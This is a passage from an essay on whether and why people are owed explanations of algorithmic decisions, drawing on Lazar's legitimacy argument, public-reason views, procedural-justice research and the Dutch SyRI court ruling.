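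The obvious reply is that the people who use the system can supply the reasons. The bank's managers decided to rely on the model, and they can say why. They might tell the applicant, "Of past borrowers with scores like yours, one in ten failed to repay, and we don't lend at that level of risk." That is a real reason and the bank's own, but it is rather thin, because the bank would give it to everyone with her score and doesn't mention anything she has done. A person who wants the bank to consider her as an individual may find it hardly better than no explanation.

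If the managers can give no better reason, the argument from respect supports changing how they decide rather than buying better explanation software. They could use a readable model, or have a loan officer decide on grounds he can state, with the opaque model in a supporting role, as Buijsman recommends. The employer in the example should stop scoring eyebrows. The employer cannot object that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, because the employer's own choice of hiring method made it impossible to give a reason.

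Taylor concludes instead that we should judge automated decisions by their outcomes rather than ask for explanations. That may well be the better way to pursue fairness and prevent wider harm. But it can't satisfy someone who thinks people deserve reasons whatever those reasons achieve, because the bank's refusal was already correct when judged by its outcome. Whether Taylor's proposal leaves anything out depends on whether the applicant was right to object to the clerk's answer, and we can't determine that from data on outcomes.

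### What it shows that people feel fairly treated

Data on people's feelings might help answer this question. Decades of research by the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, among others, suggest that people care about how a decision was made as well as whether it went their way. Metikoš and van Domselaar summarise one influential explanation, that people infer how much they count as members of their society from how officials treat them. In a 1990 experiment, Lind and colleagues let some students comment on a work target only after someone else had set it. The comments couldn't change anything, but these students still considered the procedure fairer than students who had no say did.

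The findings on explanations of algorithms are more mixed. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied groups that used an algorithm to divide goods. Telling people which standard of fairness the algorithm followed didn't, by itself, make the result seem fairer. Explaining who got what made it seem fairer in some cases and less fair in others. Letting the group adjust the division consistently made it seem fairer, much as the chance to contest the decision did in Yurrita and colleagues' loan study. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues found that the style of an explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles.

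Even if explanations had made everyone feel fairly treated, that wouldn't show that anybody owed them, because people can feel respected when they aren't. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the favour was small, 60 percent of people agreed if she gave no reason, and 93 percent agreed if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason to let her go first. About the same share, 94 percent, agreed when she gave a real reason, that she was in a rush. The study measured whether people gave way, not whether they felt respected, but a bank could easily exploit the same weakness with letters that only sound like explanations.

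People can also feel slighted when nobody has wronged them, as a candidate may after losing a fair election. If the feeling were what mattered, explanation would again be only a means, and an invented reason that left the applicant feeling the same would be as good as the true one. Anyone who objects to the invented reason must think she can be wronged without knowing it.

The research bears on the argument from respect in a more limited way, because what counts as a sign of respect depends partly on custom, as with taking off one's hat. If people in a society generally take an unexplained refusal as a message that they don't matter, then a bank that knows this and gives no reasons is treating them dismissively, whatever its managers think of them. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to find out whether people do take it that way, and whether the custom is changing. People who have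 grown up with automated refusals may come to expect no reasons and not feel insulted when they get none. A defender of the argument from respect would then have to say whether the duty to explain had lapsed or people had merely got used to worse treatment.

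## Explanation as part of legitimate authority

A citizen may have a claim to know how people in power make decisions about others, even if she has never applied for anything and so has never been insulted by an unexplained refusal. If a benefits office uses software to choose whose homes its inspectors visit, it acts under laws that parliament passed in her name, and she is one of the voters who could have those laws changed.

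In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power must be able to explain how they use it, and that they owe this primarily to the political community as a whole, but also to the people they make decisions about.

### Why citizens must be able to judge power

Lazar uses "power" to mean the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI can concentrate this power. For example, courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS, a secret commercial program, to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could affect these decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

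Lazar thinks that people with power must use it in the right way as well as for good ends, and calls the first requirement procedural legitimacy. They must stay within set limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let people see and answer the case against them. Others must be able to challenge them and, if necessary, replace them. They must also have proper authority, which comes from the people subject to their power, usually through democratic procedures. These standards partly restore equality between citizens and officials, because citizens choose the officials and set limits on their power.

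Lazar then argues that power meets these standards only if citizens can find out whether it does. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, using a computer system that works in secret and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger who claims to be a constable orders you to pick up some litter. The claim may be true, but neither you nor any passer-by can check it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Similarly, citizens who can't tell whether officials are treating them as equals don't have an equal relationship with those officials.

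The last step is that citizens can find this out only if officials can explain how they decide. Lazar derives several kinds of explanation from the standards:

| What citizens need to judge | What officials must be able to explain |
|---|---|
| Whether the system applies rules that officials are entitled to apply | The rules, and how anyone adapted them to suit the software |
| Whether decisions rest on proper evidence | The data used to build and run the system |
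| Whether it treats like cases alike | Whether changing only an irrelevant characteristic, such as race, would change the result |
| Whether decisions are reliable or lucky | Whether a trivial change in the data, or an equally good model, would have reversed them |
| Who is responsible | What each designer, manager and official contributed |
| Whether those people had authority | A record tracing their powers back to the body that granted them |

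The constable example shows that citizens need more than explanations. A badge and a public register would solve the town's problem, even if nobody could say why the system picked a particular person. But for citizens to know whether a benefits office uses proper evidence and treats like cases alike, someone has to describe how the office makes its decisions.

On Lazar's account, officials must be able to explain their decisions when asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could use, but they don't have to explain every decision to every citizen. An explanation of the whole system is often enough. Where publishing an explanation would help people cheat or help an enemy, officials can give it privately to the citizens' representatives. Lazar gives the example of an army that uses AI against an adversary.

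Lazar also answers Alex John London's argument that in medicine, accuracy can matter more than explanation. Patients can reasonably accept a treatment nobody understands because trials have tested it, they have grounds to trust their doctors, and their doctors want them to recover. These conditions are often missing when an office uses AI to exercise power. For instance, a fraud investigator and a benefit claimant don't want the same outcome, and perhaps no trial could show whether the office is investigating the right people.

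### Maclure's argument from public reason

In 2021 the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argued for a strong explainability requirement on the basis of public reason, the idea that power must rest on reasons all citizens could accept, whatever their religious or moral views. Binns had already applied this idea to algorithms in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018).

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reconstructs Maclure's argument that decisions affecting people's vital interests must rest on publicly available reasons that fit a shared conception of justice. People can't assess those reasons if nobody can explain how an automated decision was made, so Maclure concludes that the law should require organisations to show that they can explain and justify such decisions.

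Maclure is concerned mainly with the reasons behind decisions, while Lazar focuses on whether the people making them have the authority to do so. Lazar argues that a justification alone is not enough, because it can show that a decision was permissible without showing how officials reached it or whether they were entitled to make it. Citizens may also need an explanation most when a decision has no good justification.

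Both reject the excuse that AI may be opaque because human minds are too. Maclure thinks this excuse compares a single brain with a single neural network and overlooks the institutions people work within. A judge, for instance, holds public hearings and writes judgments that can be appealed, so other people can examine the reasoning. Institutions can provide some of this scrutiny for AI as well, and Maclure considers them more trustworthy in many cases than software that interprets a model.

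Da Silva objects that public reason requires reasons for *permitting* a tool, and people can have those reasons without knowing how the tool works. Before doctors use a new diagnostic system, ethics boards may examine the research, trials may measure its performance, and regulators may review its safety and effectiveness. Citizens can dispute the grounds for approval even if the system is opaque.

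This is persuasive for a diagnostic tool, because people largely agree on what it should achieve, but less so for a system that selects people for investigation. Such a system might find fraud quite accurately by concentrating on immigrants, and evidence of its accuracy wouldn't answer the complaint that it targets them. Citizens would need to know at least which factors it used to select people.

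### The SyRI case

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerns such a system. The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil society groups sued the state over it, joined by the country's largest trade union federation.

Public bodies such as municipalities, benefits agencies and the tax authority could ask the minister to run SyRI for a joint project. One organisation linked their files under pseudonyms. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. A risk model then awarded points for each warning sign. One of the state's examples was a person who received social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance for married couples. If the points reached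 a set threshold, analysts at a government inspectorate examined the data with the pseudonyms removed, discarded false alarms, and could have a "risk report" sent to the bodies that had asked for the project.

A risk report marked someone as worth investigating. According to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020), the responsible agency might then check its records, visit the person's home or hold a hearing to prepare sanctions. The report couldn't be the only basis for a sanction, but it could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

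#### What the state kept secret

The state did not disclose the risk model, the warning signs or the data used in any particular project. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data, or that a risk report about them existed. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether they were in the register, but they would first have had to suspect that they might be in it.

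The state also withheld the model from the judges because, it said, people who knew how it worked could change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told them that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records. The claimants thought it involved self-learning software. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI wasn't using such software at the time, but they couldn't check the state's account of the system, and the law allowed the state to introduce self-learning models later.

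#### What the judges held

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges agreed that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it, but in its published summary the court described the use of SyRI as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

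Verification mattered because a person named in a risk report could hardly defend herself without knowing what had produced it. Without verification, people not named in a report couldn't tell whether the state had good grounds for processing their data, and outsiders couldn't check whether the warning signs indicated fraud. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the model would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. The inspectorate's analysts checked the results, but the judges didn't consider this enough because the final selection was also secret. They also objected that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used.

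In the judges' view, the law had to either let outsiders see how the model worked or make up for the secrecy with other protections, and it did neither. They did not order the state to publish its models, and they left open the possibility that a partly secret system could be lawful. But someone other than its operators would have to be able to check it, perhaps independent experts who examine it before each project.

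#### Whether individual explanations would have cured the fault

If the state had sent every person with a risk report a faithful explanation of it, the woman with two inconsistent allowances could have shown that one record was out of date. This would have met one of the judges' objections and perhaps spared her a home visit.

Most of the other objections would have remained. Imagine two districts, each with 50 people who claim benefits they aren't entitled to. The government runs SyRI only in the poorer district and finds all 50 there. Each of them receives a letter with a true and clear explanation, while the 50 in the richer district hear nothing. The letters don't mention that the government searched only one district. Recipients could learn this only from an account of how it chose the districts. Such letters also wouldn't reach the thousands of residents whose data SyRI processed without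 producing a report, or show whether the warning signs had been tested.

Individual explanations would therefore have helped some of the people SyRI flagged, but the main fault was that nobody independent could examine the system as a whole.

### The duty of public authorities to give reasons

Public authorities had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used AI. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes this duty in the right to good administration. The article binds the EU's own institutions, but EU law imposes a similar duty on national authorities when they apply it, and many countries have such duties of their own.

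Lawyers commonly give three purposes for the duty to give reasons. Reasons help the person affected decide whether to accept or challenge a decision, and they help a court review it. The duty also disciplines the official, who has to find a defensible ground before acting and may notice that there isn't one. An official who has given a reason in public is also under some pressure to act consistently with it later.

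Cofone argues in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (2026) that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, although AI sometimes makes this harder. The Dutch government's constitutional advisers went further in an opinion that the SyRI judges quoted. They thought an authority that relied even partly on a self-learning system could not properly justify its decisions.

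When a language model writes the reasons for a decision after an official has made it, those reasons don't constrain the official's choice, and they help a court only if they are the real grounds for the decision.

All three purposes are practical, and they only partly explain how EU judges enforce the duty. Judges may annul a decision for lack of reasons even if the person who sued never raised the point, which suggests that the public has an interest in reasoned decisions beyond that person's case. But they have also refused to annul decisions on this ground when the institution had no discretion and would have had to decide the same way again. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the view that reasons are owed regardless of what they achieve.

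The duty also covers less than Lazar wants, because it applies to individual decisions. A municipality that stopped a benefit after a home visit could truthfully cite what its inspectors found as the reason, without mentioning that it had used a secret model to select that home for a visit.

### Whether publishing the rules would be enough

If citizens are the main audience, perhaps governments should publish and debate their rules and not give individual explanations at all. Pamuk comes close to this view in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that officials should publicly justify a system's aims, design and effects on different groups, in language that people without technical training can follow.

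One of Pamuk's examples is the algorithm that the British government used to assign school-leaving grades in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It relied partly on each school's past results. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools suffered most. An explanation to one student might have been that a higher ranking within her school would have raised her grade, but she would not have learned from it about the advantage that other schools had. The public could identify the unfairness once the government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results close to those of earlier years. Protests followed, and two senior officials left their posts.

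Pamuk also argues that individual explanations can increase a government's power over people. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to find foreign students whose social media showed support for terrorist groups, so that it could revoke their visas. If it told a student that she would have kept her visa had she not used a certain political slogan, other students would learn which words to avoid. This would help them keep their visas, but it would also let the government control what they said, and they still would not know whether its definition of support for terrorism was defensible.

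Publication alone doesn't solve the problem either, because it can open a rule to experts without enabling ordinary citizens to hold anyone to account for it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county has released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased, and Pamuk complains that officials have never publicly defended the choices behind it to the families most affected.

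Pamuk thinks Lazar's standards are too legalistic. The British grading algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not unlawfully discriminate, yet the public reasonably judged it unfair. This is a good objection to relying on procedure alone, but Lazar also wants officials to reveal the value judgements in a system's design so that citizens can reject them. That would have exposed the decision to preserve schools' past results. Pamuk and Lazar disagree less about what officials should disclose than about how citizens should judge it.

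Publishing and debating rules doesn't show that officials followed them in a particular case. A claimant can't tell from a statement of an opaque model's aims whether the model used someone else's income. Auditors can check a sample of cases, but hers may not be in it. Lazar's own account of procedural legitimacy includes letting people see the evidence and reasons for a decision against them. The argument from legitimate authority therefore supports individual explanations as one of several safeguards. An authority needs to be able to give an explanation to anyone who asks, but doesn't have to send one to everybody.

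### Between a means and an end

Suppose election officials count the votes honestly and then burn every ballot before anyone else can check the count. The right candidate has won, but the losing side still has good grounds to reject the result, because an election is supposed to settle who governs in a way that voters can verify. Being open to checking is therefore part of what makes the result binding on people who voted the other way, as well as a means to an accurate count.

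If Lazar is right, the ability to account for decisions is part of legitimate authority in the same sense. It has value beyond preventing errors, but that value comes from its place in a just relationship between citizens and those who govern them, so explanations given outside that relationship don't have it. A benefits office that explained its decisions perfectly to a foreign historian but refused to explain them to its own citizens would not meet this requirement.

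Citizens could let an independent auditor examine SyRI for them, just as they let observers watch vote counts. They would need some way to judge the auditor, such as published findings, known methods and a parliament that can remove the auditor for poor work. A different body can give the account, but some body must, because citizens eventually need their own grounds for accepting what they are told. An explanation of a particular output is easier to replace. If a clear rule, a complete file and a good appeal let a claimant do everything she could have done with the explanation, the authority loses no legitimacy by omitting it.

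The argument doesn't work for people who value democracy only for its results. They could agree that governments should explain themselves because secrecy tends to lead to bad government, and still deny that a perfectly wise secret government would lack anything. Lazar replies that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. Anyone who accepts this believes that the way people are governed matters apart from the results, and most explainability requirements for public authorities can reasonably rest on that belief. Those who reject it have to treat explanation as a means.

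### Private lenders and employers

Banks don't govern anyone, so it's unclear how much of this applies to them. Lazar distinguishes three ways a community can authorise power. A tax authority acts in the community's name, with public money and legal powers. Some companies act on the community's behalf, by doing work that the state could have done. Other private companies act only with the community's permission.

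Lazar's example of the second kind is online copyright enforcement. The law shields platforms from liability for pirated material as long as they remove it promptly, so they have built software to find it. They have more to lose by leaving pirated films up than by taking lawful ones down, so they remove too much. Lazar thinks they are rewriting copyright law without authority, and that people need explanations to see this happening. He thinks such companies should meet much the same standards as a public authority.

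An ordinary lender or employer belongs to the third kind. It must be able to show that it has permission to do what it does, which for a bank means holding a licence and obeying the laws on lending and discrimination. It can largely show this to regulators, who can see documents that the public can't. Lazar thinks that whether the further standards of procedural legitimacy apply depends on the case. On this ground, the applicant whom the bank refused has only a weak claim to learn why she scored 450.

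The bank might add that she agreed to its terms. Lazar answers a similar argument about online platforms by saying that consent counts for little without a reasonable alternative. She has alternatives if twenty banks each assess applicants differently. But if all of them buy the same score from one company, a low score shuts her out everywhere, and that company decides who can borrow even though voters never gave it that job. The same could happen to job seekers if most employers in a region used one hiring system.

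The case for a public account therefore grows with a company's control over something people need, and it applies to whoever sets the rule. In the shared score example, that is the company that designed the score more than the banks that use it. The company would owe the public a defence of how it scores people, including what it counts and whom this disadvantages. A lender with many competitors owes the public much less, so a legal right to individual reasons from that lender has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as the applicant's need to contest the refusal.
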